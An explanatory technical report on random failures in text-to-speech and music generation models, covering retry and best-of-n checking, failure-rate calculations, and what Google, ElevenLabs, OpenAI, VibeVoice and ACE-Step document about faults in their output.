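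On a test set designed to expose unstable models, this repair method reduced the failure rate of VoiceCraft, an open model that generates speech token by token, from 34% to 20%. The rate for F5-TTS fell from 14% to 6% in the results table, though the paper's text gives the starting rate as 12%. Much of the reduction came from locating errors, since using only the quality score left the rates at 30% and 10%. One in five VoiceCraft recordings still failed, so checking and regeneration together are far from perfect.

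Developers also use checks to delete bad recordings from training data. Chou, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *A Self-Refining Framework for Enhancing ASR Using TTS-Synthesized Data*, generated about 10,000 hours of Mandarin speech to train a recogniser. They transcribed it with a small version of Whisper and compared the transcripts with the original text as phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, so that a wrong character with the right pronunciation didn't count as an error. They deleted recordings with a phoneme error rate of 60% or more, which left 4,000 hours.

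Probably less than 60% of the speech was so badly wrong, so the small recogniser may have rejected a lot of good speech. That matters little when synthetic speech is easy to generate and nobody is waiting for it. In a live service, a check that rejected 60% of recordings would require 2.5 attempts per request on average.

### The effect of retries on the visible failure rate

How many failures a retry system hides depends on the single-attempt failure rate $p$, the share $r$ of failures that the check catches, and the share $f$ of good outputs that it wrongly rejects. Each attempt has one of four outcomes. The percentages are for $p = 5\%$, $r = 90\%$ and $f = 2\%$.

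| | Check accepts | Check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty output | $p(1-r)$ = 0.5% | $pr$ = 4.5% |
| Good output | $(1-p)(1-f)$ = 93.1% | $(1-p)f$ = 1.9% |

The chance that the check accepts an attempt is the sum of the left-hand column:

$$a = p(1-r) + (1-p)(1-f)$$

If the software retries until the check accepts something, a faulty output can reach the user on any attempt, provided that the check rejected all earlier ones. Adding up these possibilities gives the visible failure rate $v$:

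$$v = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (1-a)^{k-1}\,p(1-r) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

In the example, $v = 0.005/0.936$, or about 0.53%. The average number of attempts is $1/a$, or about 1.07. A service could therefore cut the failures its users hear by a factor of more than nine while generating only 7% more audio, although running the check also takes some compute. Generating three candidates for every request would take much more compute.

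Response times might give an outsider a hint that a service retries, because 6.4% of requests in this example need at least one retry and would take roughly twice as long or more. But a busy server can cause the same delays.

### Failures that persist across attempts

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same failure probability, whatever happened before. Suppose the check is perfect and the software allows three attempts. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of failing, all three fail with probability $0.05^3$, or 0.0125%, about one request in 8,000. If instead 5% of texts fail on every attempt and the rest never fail, 5% of requests still end in failure.

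Real models lie in between. With a perfect check and $n$ attempts, the share of requests that end in failure is the average of $p(x)^n$ over all inputs $x$. This is never lower than the average failure rate raised to the power $n$. If a few texts always fail, they soon account for most of the remaining failures. For example, if 1% of texts always fail and the others fail 4.04% of the time, the average failure rate is again 5%. After three attempts, about 1.01% of requests still fail, and nearly all of them involve the texts that always fail.

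Asaria and colleagues' results show this pattern. If attempts were independent, Llasa-3B's failure rate would have fallen from 10.8% to 1.2% with two attempts and 0.13% with three. It actually fell to 4.2% and 3.3%, so four of the 120 texts failed all three times. One possible cause is that the team limited this model to 1,024 new tokens, or about 20 seconds of audio, and retrying doesn't help a text that needs longer. On the hard set, 15.4% of texts still failed after two attempts, compared with 7.2% expected if attempts were independent, but the difference is only two texts.

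Only two of ten texts with rare words such as "otorhinolaryngologist" produced a faithful reading within three attempts. Texts that repeat a word many times cause a similar problem.

The cause that persists across attempts can also be in another part of the request, such as the transcript of the voice sample. Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, tested Qwen3-TTS in its default voice-cloning mode, which uses a voice sample and its transcript. Replacing one word of the transcript raised the share of recordings that their automatic rule flagged as hallucinated from 1.1% to 14.4%, and with three-word transcripts the share was 65%. At that last rate, even if attempts were otherwise independent, three in a row would all be flagged 27% of the time, so correcting the transcript would help more than retrying.

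Unlimited retries are especially risky with texts that the model never reads correctly. If the check catches 90% of faulty recordings, the software retries until the check misses one, on average on the tenth attempt, and then delivers it. With a limit of three attempts, the user gets an error message 73% of the time and a faulty recording 27% of the time. These figures assume that the check's mistakes are independent; if it always misses a particular fault, it will accept the first attempt with that fault.

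### What checks miss

Generating more candidates makes a good one more likely, but *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that this doesn't guarantee the check will select it. Selection with a speech recogniser can favour recordings that suit the recogniser's biases.

Yu and Kang (2026), in *Best-of-N TTS Evaluation is Confounded by ASR Family Alignment*, tested how the choice of speech recogniser affects selection among several attempts, using F5-TTS and 1,127 English texts. When they measured errors with Whisper, a perfect choice among three candidates would have lowered the word error rate from 2.04% to 1.42%. Selection by a compressed relative of Whisper achieved 26.0% of this possible improvement, compared with 7.9% for a wav2vec 2.0 model. When they measured errors with a larger wav2vec 2.0 model instead, the Whisper relative achieved 18.2% of the possible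 improvement and the smaller wav2vec 2.0 model 26.1%. Part of the measured improvement therefore comes from agreement between related recognisers.

More candidates didn't always help. When wav2vec 2.0 chose among five, the Whisper-graded error rate was 2.20%, slightly worse than with no selection. Combining both recognisers' rankings of ten candidates reduced the average error rate across three graders by 12%. These effects are smaller than those Asaria and colleagues found, probably because F5-TTS makes few errors on these texts and a single misheard word is harder to judge than silence or a loop.

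With enough candidates, a search can also find outputs that score well without being better. *Inference-time Scaling for Diffusion-based Audio Super-resolution* (2025) calls this verifier hacking. It tested models that restore missing high frequencies in recordings. When the search maximised voice similarity or a score for pleasant sound, word accuracy improved little further or fell beyond roughly 8 to 16 candidates.

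Transcripts also omit much of what listeners notice. Liu and colleagues point out that recognisers are insensitive to misplaced pauses and errors of intonation, so a recording can have a perfect transcript and still sound wrong. One response is to combine several measures. *Modeling, Scaling, and Decoding* (2026), on speech that includes nonverbal sounds, ranks five candidates this way. But it scales each measure relative to those five, so it selects one even if all five are bad, unless the developer adds a minimum standard.

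A simple check can look far better in an audit than it would be in use. Baroudi and colleagues checked recordings from Qwen3-TTS and other models with a rule based only on duration. It flags a recording that takes more than one second per word or lasts over 1.5 times as long as a real recording of the same text. Two of the team listened to 100 flagged and 100 unflagged recordings and found hallucinations in 54 of the flagged ones and 3 of the unflagged ones. The rule therefore caught 54 of the 57 recordings with hallucinations in this sample, or 94.7%.

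That percentage depends on the audit having sampled equal numbers of flagged and unflagged recordings, but unflagged ones are far more common in practice. The rule flagged 4.1% of recordings from Qwen3-TTS in its default cloning mode. If the audit's proportions apply there, about 5.1% of the recordings contained hallucinations, and the rule caught only 43% of them while rejecting 2% of the good ones. Only $r$ differs much from the worked example, but that difference would raise the visible failure rate after retries from 0.53% to 3%. The estimate is rough because it depends on three missed recordings. A live service also wouldn't have the real recording to compare against, and this kind of duration limit doesn't catch speech that stops too early.

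### Delay and loss of variety

Best-of-n selection adds work to every request, whereas retries delay only the requests that need them. In Yu and Kang's test, producing and checking three candidates raised the computing time per second of speech from 0.19 to 0.38 seconds. That is still faster than playback, but the same hardware can handle only half as many requests. A provider can shorten the wait by generating candidates in parallel, but it still has to pay for the extra computing.

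Selection can also make speech less varied. A check for clear words may reject a whispered or unusually paced reading that suits the text. This hardly matters for a train announcement, but an author who wants several different readings of a line of dialogue may prefer the rejected ones. Improving one measure of quality can also lower another. When Ye and colleagues added the Whisper check for the hard Chinese texts, the 8B model's voice-similarity score fell slightly, from 0.785 to 0.767.

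### Checking speech that is already playing

A voice assistant often starts playing its answer before it has finished generating it. It then can't compare complete recordings or retract words the user has already heard, so it has to detect a fault in the few seconds between generating the audio and playing it.

*Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech* (Wang, Durmuş and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this developed at Argmax, where the whole team works. The method uses the parts of the model's attention that follow the text as the model speaks. The software divides the text into equal sections and counts how many generation steps the model spends on each. If the model moves past a section too quickly, it has probably skipped something. If it stays far too long, it is probably repeating or inventing words. The software then goes back to where the problem began, changes the seed and generates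 that part again. It also forces the attention to follow the text until the model has passed the point where the fault was detected.

Replacing faulty speech before the listener hears it requires a buffer of unplayed audio. Suppose the software generates speech four times faster than real time and needs three seconds of audio to detect a skip. Replacing those three seconds takes another 0.75 seconds, so the software must stay at least 3.75 seconds ahead of the listener. Building that lead delays the first word by almost a second, which is noticeable in conversation but doesn't matter for an audiobook.

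The team tested the method on call-centre dialogues with ten seeds per text. For texts of at least 1,500 words, the word error rate of Qwen3-TTS-0.6B averaged 16.6% and reached 35.2% in the worst of the ten runs. The method reduced these rates to 2.9% and 3.4%. On texts under 500 words, it left both rates unchanged, whereas forcing the attention to follow the text all the time made the worst run slightly less accurate.

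The method worked less well for VoxCPM2, another open model. On texts of at least 1,300 words, 70% of runs had a long skip or hallucination without the method and 57% with it. Wang, Durmuş and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the model's limited ability to stay coherent, which regeneration doesn't fix. The method also needs the model's internal attention values, which providers and anyone running open weights can read. A customer who receives only audio from a hosted service can't add this check.

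## What Google, ElevenLabs and OpenAI say about failures in their hosted voices

Google, ElevenLabs and OpenAI all admit to faults in their hosted voices. Customers can check the audio they receive and request it again if it is faulty, and in May 2026 Google advised developers to automate this because one of its speech models sometimes failed at random. That advice is some evidence against the claim that hosted services hide their failures. OpenAI also describes a program that cuts off one kind of fault as it happens, but none of the three companies describes retrying faulty audio internally.

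### From a stray token to a 500 error

In the May 2026 version of its developer guide, *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, Google warns that Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, a preview model that reads text aloud, occasionally returns text tokens instead of audio tokens. Google doesn't explain why. It builds its speech models on a large language model, so the vocabulary probably contains both kinds of token, in which case random sampling can pick the wrong kind.

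When the model picks a text token, Google's server rejects the output and returns no audio, only error 500, the standard web code for a server fault. Google says this occurs "randomly in a very small percentage of requests" and advises developers to build in automatic retries. If a company used the model to make podcasts, its software would receive the error and send the request again. Listeners would hear only the audio from the second attempt and would not learn of the failure.

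The warning doesn't rule out retries inside Google's systems. If 1% of attempts failed independently and Google retried each failure once before returning an error, developers would see errors in 0.01% of requests, also a very small percentage. Google gives no figure, and the error rate alone wouldn't show whether the fault is rare or is more common but mostly corrected by retries.

The same guide describes other problems that can occur without an error code. The voice may not match the speaker the developer selected, and its quality may drift in recordings longer than a few minutes. The classifier that recognises requests for speech can also misclassify vague prompts. The service may then reject a legitimate request as prohibited content, or the model may read the style instructions aloud.

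By October 2026, Google had rewritten its *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)* guide around two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and a cheaper Flash-Lite version. The guide's list of limitations no longer includes stray text tokens, but Google doesn't mention a fix. It may simply have dropped a warning about an older model, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS Preview, which it still lists as supported. Voice drift has also disappeared from the list, but Google still discusses it in its advice on prompts, where it says the most common cause is a long description of a character.

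Google does describe a change to address voices reading stage directions aloud. Developers now put style instructions in a separate field, and the new models treat the main text strictly as a transcript. If this works, the models will make the mistake less often, and fewer errors will need to be hidden.

### Faulty audio marked as a success

Posts on Google's developer forum describe worse faults that produced no error code. People post there because something has gone wrong, so the reports can show that a fault reached customers but not how often it did.

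In *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS SSE sometimes returns exactly 20s*, a developer working with Hebrew text describes audio that stopped before the end of the script. The response had status 200, the web code for success, and contained 960,000 bytes of audio at 48,000 bytes per second, or exactly 20 seconds. A second try often gave the full text in about 30 seconds. If the model were producing a stop token too early, the recordings should end at varying points, so a cut at exactly 20 seconds suggests a fault in the software that delivers the audio in pieces.

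The response's finish reason was "OTHER" instead of "STOP", which hinted at a problem. The developer does not rely on this alone and transcribes suspicious recordings before accepting them. However, the developer was streaming the audio, which Google's May guide listed as unsupported for its speech models.

*Silence in audio files generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview TTS*, a report by user2794, describes the opposite fault. A text of about 500 characters sometimes produced a file lasting 10 minutes and 55 seconds, with a few spoken words followed by silence. The user suspected that generation had reached a limit of about 16,000 tokens. If the model uses 25 tokens per second of audio, 16,384 tokens would last 10 minutes and 55 seconds, which matches the length of the file. The model had probably failed to produce a stop token, as open speech models sometimes do.

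Repeating the request usually produced normal audio. Another user in the thread said the silences stopped after they went back to the default temperature, but they reported no counts.

These files strongly suggest that Google was not checking that model's output thoroughly at the time. Five hundred characters is roughly 85 words, which takes about half a minute to read aloud. Baroudi and colleagues flagged recordings from open models that ran longer than one second per word. Even that simple rule would have caught an 11-minute file, so Google either ran no such check or delivered the file anyway.

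### A customer's own checks

The most detailed report, *Gemini TTS Multi-Speaker Mode*, comes from a company that makes podcasts with Gemini voices. It describes 34 incidents over three weeks. Some recordings contained only 13 to 46% of the expected audio. For example, a 1,078-character script that should have taken about 72 seconds to read produced only 24 seconds of audio. The same script worked on a retry.

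The podcast company wrote its own software to check the finish reason, compare the recording's length with the expected length, and split difficult scripts into smaller pieces. It estimated that 30 to 40% of its requests were wasted on retries, though this is one customer's rough estimate from an unusually bad period. If each failed attempt leads to one retry, the estimate implies a failure rate of 30 to 40% per attempt, far above the "very small percentage" that Google later gave for stray text tokens in a different model. Podcast listeners may have heard none of these failures, because the company was catching them and retrying.

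Retrying didn't fix every fault. With some scripts, the model added a line such as "Not as obvious, right?" at the same point on every attempt. At other times it skipped lines and repeated earlier ones in their place. The company also found that Google's default safety filters cut off news scripts about crime and politics. The response again gave the reason as "OTHER", so a developer could see that the output had stopped but couldn't tell whether the stop was deliberate or random.

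Eventually the company sent identical requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview TTS through two of Google's services. Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, cut off 7 of 12 pieces on the first attempt, while the Gemini Developer API cut off none. The company says that repeated tests gave the same pattern, and that Google's support staff attributed it to different infrastructure and the after-effects of a capacity incident. That explanation is second-hand, but the comparison itself suggests a fault in the serving stack rather than the model, like those Anthropic reported in 2025.

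### Regenerating speech by hand

ElevenLabs, a synthetic voice company, leaves much of the checking to its users. The company's *Troubleshooting* describes its models as non-deterministic and lists a rare problem called corrupt speech, in which the audio comes out muffled or distorted. This happens unpredictably, and the company writes that "we have not identified a cause". It advises users to regenerate the affected section.

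Here the user has to notice the fault, decide that it is serious enough and request another attempt. ElevenLabs' editing program, Studio, lets them replace one section without regenerating the whole text. For occasional glitches or sharp breaths between paragraphs, the company recommends regenerating the preceding paragraph, because the problem often starts there. Checking by ear works well for a short advertisement, but a full check of a ten-hour audiobook takes at least ten hours, and any fault the user misses reaches the audience.

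ElevenLabs may still run its own checks. A check based on transcripts could catch missing words but might let muffled speech through, since muffled speech can contain all the right words. But ElevenLabs gives no sign of such a check in its advice, and it acknowledges wrong words too, including mispronunciations that seem "somewhat arbitrary" and are more common with certain voices and texts.

ElevenLabs also warns that a voice may change accent or language partway through, especially in long recordings, and recommends keeping each request under 800 to 900 characters, which is only about a minute of speech. Open models have the same trouble with long texts, and a larger model isn't necessarily more reliable. In the call-centre tests by Wang, Durmuş and colleagues, the larger Qwen3-TTS did even worse than the smaller one on texts of at least 1,500 words, with an average word error rate of 29.9%.

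They also found that the usual score for voice similarity can miss a short change of speaker because it averages over the whole recording. When they scored eight-second windows instead, the smaller Qwen3-TTS, given a two-minute voice sample, had a similarity of 0.01 in its worst window, where 1 means a perfect match. A service that checked only the average could deliver a recording in which the voice briefly changes to someone else's.

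### When GPT-4o copied the user's voice

OpenAI has described an automatic check for a failure in GPT-4o, a model it released in 2024 that can listen and reply in speech. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's report on the model's risks and safeguards, testers saw rare cases in which the model unintentionally replied in an imitation of the user's voice. The model could generate a voice from a short clip, and the user's speech in a conversation supplies one.

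OpenAI dealt with voice imitation in two ways. In post-training, it used recordings in its preset voices as examples of correct answers, which should make imitation less likely. It also built a separate classifier that compares the voice with the chosen preset while the model is speaking. If they don't match, the system blocks the output and ends the conversation without retrying.

OpenAI measured the classifier by recall, the share of wrong voices it catches, and precision, the share of voices it flags that are wrong. Recall was 1.0 in English and in other languages, while precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. The test included other preset voices, recordings of people, and clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt. OpenAI doesn't give the number of clips, and it claims to catch all "meaningful" deviations, so the classifier could still miss small ones.

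Precision can be much higher in a test than in use, because real deviations are rare in use. The actual mix of test clips is unknown, but as an illustration, if half had the wrong voice, a classifier with perfect recall and a precision of 0.96 would have raised a false alarm on about 4.2% of the good clips. If only one conversation in 1,000 contained a real deviation, the same classifier would end about 43 of every 1,000 conversations, 42 of them needlessly. OpenAI acknowledges that the check ends more conversations than necessary when people aren't speaking English, a problem that doesn't show in the nearly identical precision figures.

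The 2024 safeguards also included filters to block music, mainly because of copyright. A year later, The Decoder, a news site, reported OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT's voice mode sometimes produced noises, background music or sounds like advertisements without being asked. In the June 2025 release note, copied on Devicebase (2025), OpenAI also mentioned gibberish and called these hallucinations rare. Either the music filters missed such sounds or OpenAI had changed the filters by then.

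### Checks in newer voice models

In July 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version, which can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks on what users say and on what the models generate. If these detect potentially unsafe content, the system can steer or interrupt the answer, play a spoken safety message, offer support resources in text or end the conversation. Users seem least likely to notice when the system steers the answer.

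All these checks concern unsafe content. OpenAI gives no precision or recall for a classifier that compares voices, and no rates for silence, repetition or gibberish. It says that when testers tried the models without the surrounding safeguards, the models complied with its policies by default in areas including voice cloning and impersonation. This could mean that unwanted imitation has become rarer in the models themselves, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the tests covered spontaneous imitation or only attempts to provoke it.

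OpenAI also uses automated monitors to protect against biological and chemical misuse, and these can deliberately make the service worse for people who repeatedly abuse it, so a poor answer from a hosted voice is not always a failure. The published results are already dated because OpenAI now runs the Live option in ChatGPT on a newer model, GPT-Live-1.1.

### A hosted voice and a repetitive poem

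OpenAI's text-to-speech service has produced some of the same faults as open models. In the forum thread *GPT-4o-mini-tts Issues*, the developer of Listen Later, which turns articles into podcasts, reports silences of 10 to 60 seconds, usually near the end of a recording. Sometimes the voice then repeated earlier passages and left out the final sentences. The developer had not seen these problems with OpenAI's previous speech model.

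Another user found that one article failed every time while a different one came out almost perfectly. They traced the failure to a short poem at the start of the article, which contains the lines "and err / and err again" and ends with "less" three times. This looks very similar to the weakness that Borodin and colleagues measured in open models. But the poem also has very short lines, and the user didn't test the repetition and the layout separately. Others got silences with ordinary articles and suspected that the length of the text was the cause. One found that asking for a sarcastic tone instead of a pleasant, professional one made the audio file about 50% larger and introduced long silences and repetition.

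A text that fails on every attempt provides little evidence about whether OpenAI retries. The silences are more informative, because a program can detect a minute of silence without knowing the text, and the service could at least have returned an error. Evidently it had no such check, or the check didn't work on these recordings.

### Measurements of hosted and open voices

Forum reports can't show whether hosted voices fail less often overall. The broadest independent comparison, *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), tested 31 speech configurations, including hosted services and open models. The team generated three recordings of each prompt with default settings, and at least three people rated each recording without knowing which system had produced it. The whole team works at Hume AI, which sells voice technology.

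Google's hosted Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for reliability, with 3.89 out of 5, in the part of the test that used medicine names, codes and other content where a small mistake matters. The open model Kokoro-82M scored highest for stability in long recordings, with 3.54, though Cartesia's hosted Sonic 3.5 was practically level at 3.53. Kokoro is a small model that doesn't generate audio token by token, and such models usually learn an explicit map between text and sound. That is a more likely reason for its stability than a hidden check, since Ayllon and colleagues could run Kokoro on their own machines.

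Average ratings are a poor guide to random failures. A voice that scores 4 on 95% of recordings and 1 on the rest averages 3.85, the same as a voice that never fails but always sounds slightly worse. The results would show random failures better if they gave the worst score among the three recordings of each prompt. If each recording had an independent 5% chance of failing, about 14% of prompts would have at least one failed recording.

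*MINT-Bench* (2026), which tests how well voices follow instructions, found German word error rates between 1.6% and 3.6% for five commercial voices from Google, ElevenLabs, MiniMax and OpenAI. Another model, Ming-omni-tts, had a rate of 10.7% in its larger version and 53.4% in its smaller one. Differences between models can thus be very large even without hidden retries.

Hosted voices can also score poorly. *NVV-SuperBench* (2026) tested speech with laughs, sighs and similar sounds, and measured an average error rate of 16.45% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in Chinese. For ElevenLabs, the Chinese rate was 4.13% with these sounds and 2.38% without them. Some of the difference may come from speech recognisers transcribing a laugh as a word.

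Recogniser mistakes also make small differences in error rates less meaningful. In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026), a recogniser missed 1.5% of common words but 32.9% of very rare ones in recordings of human readers. Using two more recognisers to check each word cut the apparent error rate of synthetic speech by a factor of two to three. Recogniser mistakes could therefore explain part of the gap between 1.6% and 3.6% in the German test, but not a rate of 53.4%.

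### Evidence for and against hidden failures

The table separates what the companies document from what an outsider can only infer.

| | Google | ElevenLabs | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented checks | Error when the model returns text tokens; classifier for prompts | None in its troubleshooting advice; users check by ear | Blocks on unapproved voices and music (2024); checks for unsafe content (2026) |
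| Documented failures | 500 errors, wrong voice, drift, spoken stage directions | Corrupt speech, changes of accent, glitches | Imitation of users (2024); noise and unwanted music (2025) |
| Inference only | Retries before a 500 error | Checks or selection before delivery | Checks for silence, loops or skipped words |

This evidence contradicts the claim that hosted services generally hide their random failures. The claim is correct for at least one fault, because OpenAI built a program to stop unwanted imitation before the user heard much of it. It is still unknown whether any of the three companies also discards and replaces bad recordings.

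Outsiders can't observe internal retries because rejected recordings never leave the provider's servers. The customer receives one file, which looks the same whether it was the first attempt or the third. More testing measures the visible failure rate more precisely but doesn't reveal the retries.

A provider can leave rejected attempts out of its token counts, so a bill may not show them. One user in the Gemini silence thread found a charge for 9.7 million output tokens after running at most 50 tests, which they had expected to use no more than 125,000. Even if every test had run to a limit of 16,384 tokens, the total would have been only about 820,000. Hidden generations, a billing error or a forgotten script could explain the rest, but nobody in the thread found the cause.

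A provider can hide less in live conversation because it must respond quickly. GPT-4o takes 320 milliseconds on average to answer a spoken question, which leaves no time to generate a complete reply, transcribe it and start again. The provider could still repair buffered audio before it plays. A service that returns finished files has much more time to check and regenerate them, because its customers already expect to wait.

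## VibeVoice and ACE-Step, two open audio models with unpredictable output

ChatGPT's hosted voice has sometimes played music that nobody requested. VibeVoice, a speech model that Microsoft released as open weights in August 2025, does the same. If a script opens with "Welcome to", the model may add a jingle behind the voice. Microsoft has published VibeVoice's design and some of its observations, so outsiders can trace the cause further than they can for ChatGPT. ACE-Step, an open music model, can produce a good song or a poor one from the same request, depending on the seed.

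### How music gets into the speech

*VibeVoice Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that generates up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. The software joins a sample of each voice and the script into one sequence, which a language model processes. For each slice of audio, about 0.13 seconds long, the language model's output guides a smaller network that refines random noise in ten steps. The software adds each finished slice to the sequence before generating the next. A 90-minute recording takes 40,500 slices, each starting from new noise. Each slice represents all the sound at that moment, so there is no separate music track to mute.

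Peng and colleagues write that VibeVoice "does not handle background noise, music, or other sound effects". Users can't request music, but they may hear it anyway. In its documentation, *VibeVoice-TTS*, Microsoft calls the music spontaneous and says that users can't directly control it. The table lists Microsoft's observations alongside likely explanations, all of which are inferred.

| What Microsoft reports | Likely explanation |
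|---|---|
| A voice sample with background music makes music more likely | The model imitates the whole sound of the sample, not only the voice |
| Words such as "Welcome to", "Hello" or "However" can bring music even with a clean sample | Training recordings with these words often had music |
| The supplied voice "Alice" brought more random music than others, until a fix | The sample contained traces of music or resembled recordings that did |
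| The larger model adds unexpected music less often | It distinguishes better between contexts with and without music |

Microsoft left background sound in VibeVoice's training recordings because it liked the idea of music appearing at the right moment. It also says the training data contains no music data. Both statements can be true if the data includes speech with music behind it but no songs.

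The link to greetings is inference, since Microsoft hasn't published the recordings. Podcasts often open with a greeting over a theme tune. Suppose that 10% of training clips have music, and that a greeting occurs in 40% of those clips but in only 5% of the others. The share of greetings with music is then

$$P(\text{music} \mid \text{greeting}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.40}{0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 47\%$$

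compared with about 7% for clips without a greeting. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model that faithfully imitates its data could add music to nearly half of all greetings when only a tenth of the data has any. Once music starts, it probably tends to continue, because each new slice has to follow the earlier ones. "However" fits this explanation less well, since few podcasts open with it. It may be more common in narrated videos with continuous music.

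Anyone with the weights could test the explanation by generating the same script with and without its greeting, using a hundred seeds for each, and counting the recordings with music. Microsoft has published neither such counts nor figures to support its claim that the larger model is more stable. Peng and colleagues measured word error rates of 1.11% for the smaller model and 1.29% for the larger one, but a jingle without words doesn't affect these rates.

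### The missing post-training

Microsoft says that it released VibeVoice without any post-training, which makes the model "very versatile and fun to use". Ordinary training teaches a model to imitate its recordings, including the parts that users don't want. Post-training can teach it to leave those parts out, for example through the kind of preference training that NVIDIA uses for speech. If the developers generated several readings of each greeting and trained the model towards those without music, it should fail less often on a single attempt.

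But post-training doesn't always prevent unwanted music. OpenAI had post-trained GPT-4o and built filters against music, and ChatGPT's voice mode still produced some. Microsoft's decision to keep the background sound is probably the more direct cause in VibeVoice. Removing that sound before training might have prevented most of the problem, but it might also have removed some of the atmosphere that Microsoft wanted.

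### An easter egg or a fault

Microsoft's demonstrations of VibeVoice include a clip labelled "Spontaneous Singing". The Decoder's *Microsoft's VibeVoice is a new AI podcast model* notes that some of the samples have background music even though the technical report limits the model to speech. Microsoft calls the music "a little easter egg". It says the ability to sing emerged without music in the training data, and warns that the singing may be off-key.

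Whether the music is a failure depends partly on the request. If the voice sample contains music, then music in the output has some basis in the input. With a clean sample and a plain script, it has none, so the music is a speech hallucination even if it sounds pleasant. The intended use also matters, since a hobbyist may enjoy an unexpected jingle, but an audiobook publisher would have to discard the recording.

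The main argument against calling the music a feature is that users can't control it. A producer can't rely on VibeVoice to add music at the start of every episode, and can't turn the music off. Retrying with another seed may remove unwanted music, but the user has to notice it first.

### Withdrawing a model after its release

On 5 September 2025, eleven days after the release, Microsoft wrote on the *VibeVoice* repository page that it had removed the speech-generation code because people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". In the documentation, the words "Disabled due to widespread misuse" have replaced the installation instructions. Microsoft does not mention the music in either notice. In an earlier wording, preserved in a fork, or separately maintained copy, Microsoft said it had disabled the repository "until we are confident", so it may at first have planned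 to restore it.

The model remained available after the removal. Microsoft disabled its download of the larger model but still links to the smaller model's weights. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* mirrors the model family and restores the speech-generation code from a community version. It keeps the original MIT licence, which permits copying and modification. Another copy, *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, adapts the larger model to the widely used Transformers software library.

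In the original model card, Microsoft Research promised to update the repository if it learned of undesired behaviour, and listed logging requests as a way to detect abuse. Logging can work for a demonstration that Microsoft hosts, but people can run downloaded weights without sending Microsoft anything. A provider can switch off a hosted model for everyone at once, but not weights that people have already downloaded.

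If a hosted voice added unwanted music, the provider could replace the model on its servers, and every later request would use the new one. With an open model, the developers have to publish new weights, and each user has to find out about them and download them. Mirrors may keep the old version, and people who have modified or compressed it have to repeat that work on the new weights. Suppose new weights cut a failure from 10% of recordings to 2%, but only 40% of recordings are made with them. The overall failure rate would still be 6.8%.

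Some corrections don't require new weights. Microsoft may have fixed "Alice" by replacing only the voice sample, but anyone still using an older file doesn't have the fix. For VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B, a smaller model it released in December 2025, Microsoft supplies the voices in a prepared format to reduce the risk of deepfakes. This should also stop users from accidentally supplying a sample with music, but it doesn't change copies of the earlier models.

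Users who keep an old copy of a model can also keep using settings that work. Junmin Gong, the developer of ACE-Step, makes this argument for open music models in *ACE-Step 1.5 Ultimate Guide (Must Read)*, complaining that users of hosted platforms can only accept it if the companies "secretly change models or terms". Users of open weights can also train a model further themselves. According to the ACE-Step repository, training on eight songs takes about an hour on a home graphics card, though this teaches the model a style and hasn't been proven to fix unstable output.

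### Why the seed changes the song

The model card for the first version of *ACE-Step*, developed by ACE Studio and StepFun, lists inconsistent output as a limitation. It describes the model as "highly sensitive to random seeds and input duration" and the results as "gacha-style", after Japanese machines that dispense a random toy. It also warns that pieces longer than five minutes may lose their structure.

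Gong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ACE-Step*, explain how the model turns noise into music. During training, the software mixes a compressed recording $x_0$ with random noise $z$:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = (1-\sigma)\,x_0 + \sigma z$$

The model learns the direction from the noise towards the recording. To generate a song, the software starts with pure noise at $\sigma = 1$ and follows the predicted direction in small steps until $\sigma = 0$. The seed fixes the starting noise. In the simplest case, one number describes a song and only two equally common songs exist, at −1 and 1. A perfectly trained model then moves every negative starting number to −1 and every positive one to 1. Starting points of −0.01 and 0.01 are almost the same, but they lead to different songs. In a real model, some starting points also lead to bad songs.

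Gong, Zhao and colleagues don't explain why the output is sensitive to duration, but the model's design suggests a reason. The compressed audio has about 10.77 time steps per second, so a 60-second song needs about 646 steps of noise and a 61-second song about 657. The same seed therefore generates a different-sized block of noise, and the model also has to fit the song's structure to a new length.

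This sensitivity also lets users make variations of a song they like. The software can mix some new noise into the noise the song was generated from, rather than drawing entirely new noise. A small amount should give a close variation, and a larger amount a different song.

The team had no automated evaluation during training. They judged progress by listening to the model's output every 2,000 steps, which they acknowledge made it hard to track precisely. This method would also have made rare bad seeds easy to miss.

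### What changed in ACE-Step 1.5

In *ACE-Step 1.5*, Gong, Song and colleagues (2026) set out to reduce the "generative instability observed in previous iterations". They discarded training recordings that matched their descriptions poorly and trained the model on both short and detailed descriptions. They also added a language model that expands a vague request into a plan with a tempo, key, length and structure, which leaves fewer details for the sound-generating part of the model to fill in.

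However, the planner can also add randomness. Its default temperature is 0.85, so two runs can start from different plans as well as different noise. An optional method adds more noise during generation. Gong warns that changing the seed can affect a song about as much as changing a setting, and advises users to fix the seed when they compare settings. He says that songs of 30 to 60 seconds and of two to four minutes are stable, but that very long ones may repeat themselves or lose structure. The software accepts requests for songs of up to ten minutes.

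Average lyric alignment rose from 0.9 in the first version to 26.3, and average style alignment from 28.5 to 39.1. But the team measured both with its own scoring models and used models of the same kind to filter the training data, which may favour the new version. The averages also don't show how much quality varies between seeds.

The developers want to keep some variation. Their checklist for a useful music model includes an "Anti-Gacha" requirement, meaning good results from vague requests, but also includes many diverse candidates to produce "happy accidents". Gong calls randomness "not a bug, but a feature". Randomness is easier to defend for music generation than for VibeVoice's jingles, since many different songs can satisfy a request for a sad piano ballad.

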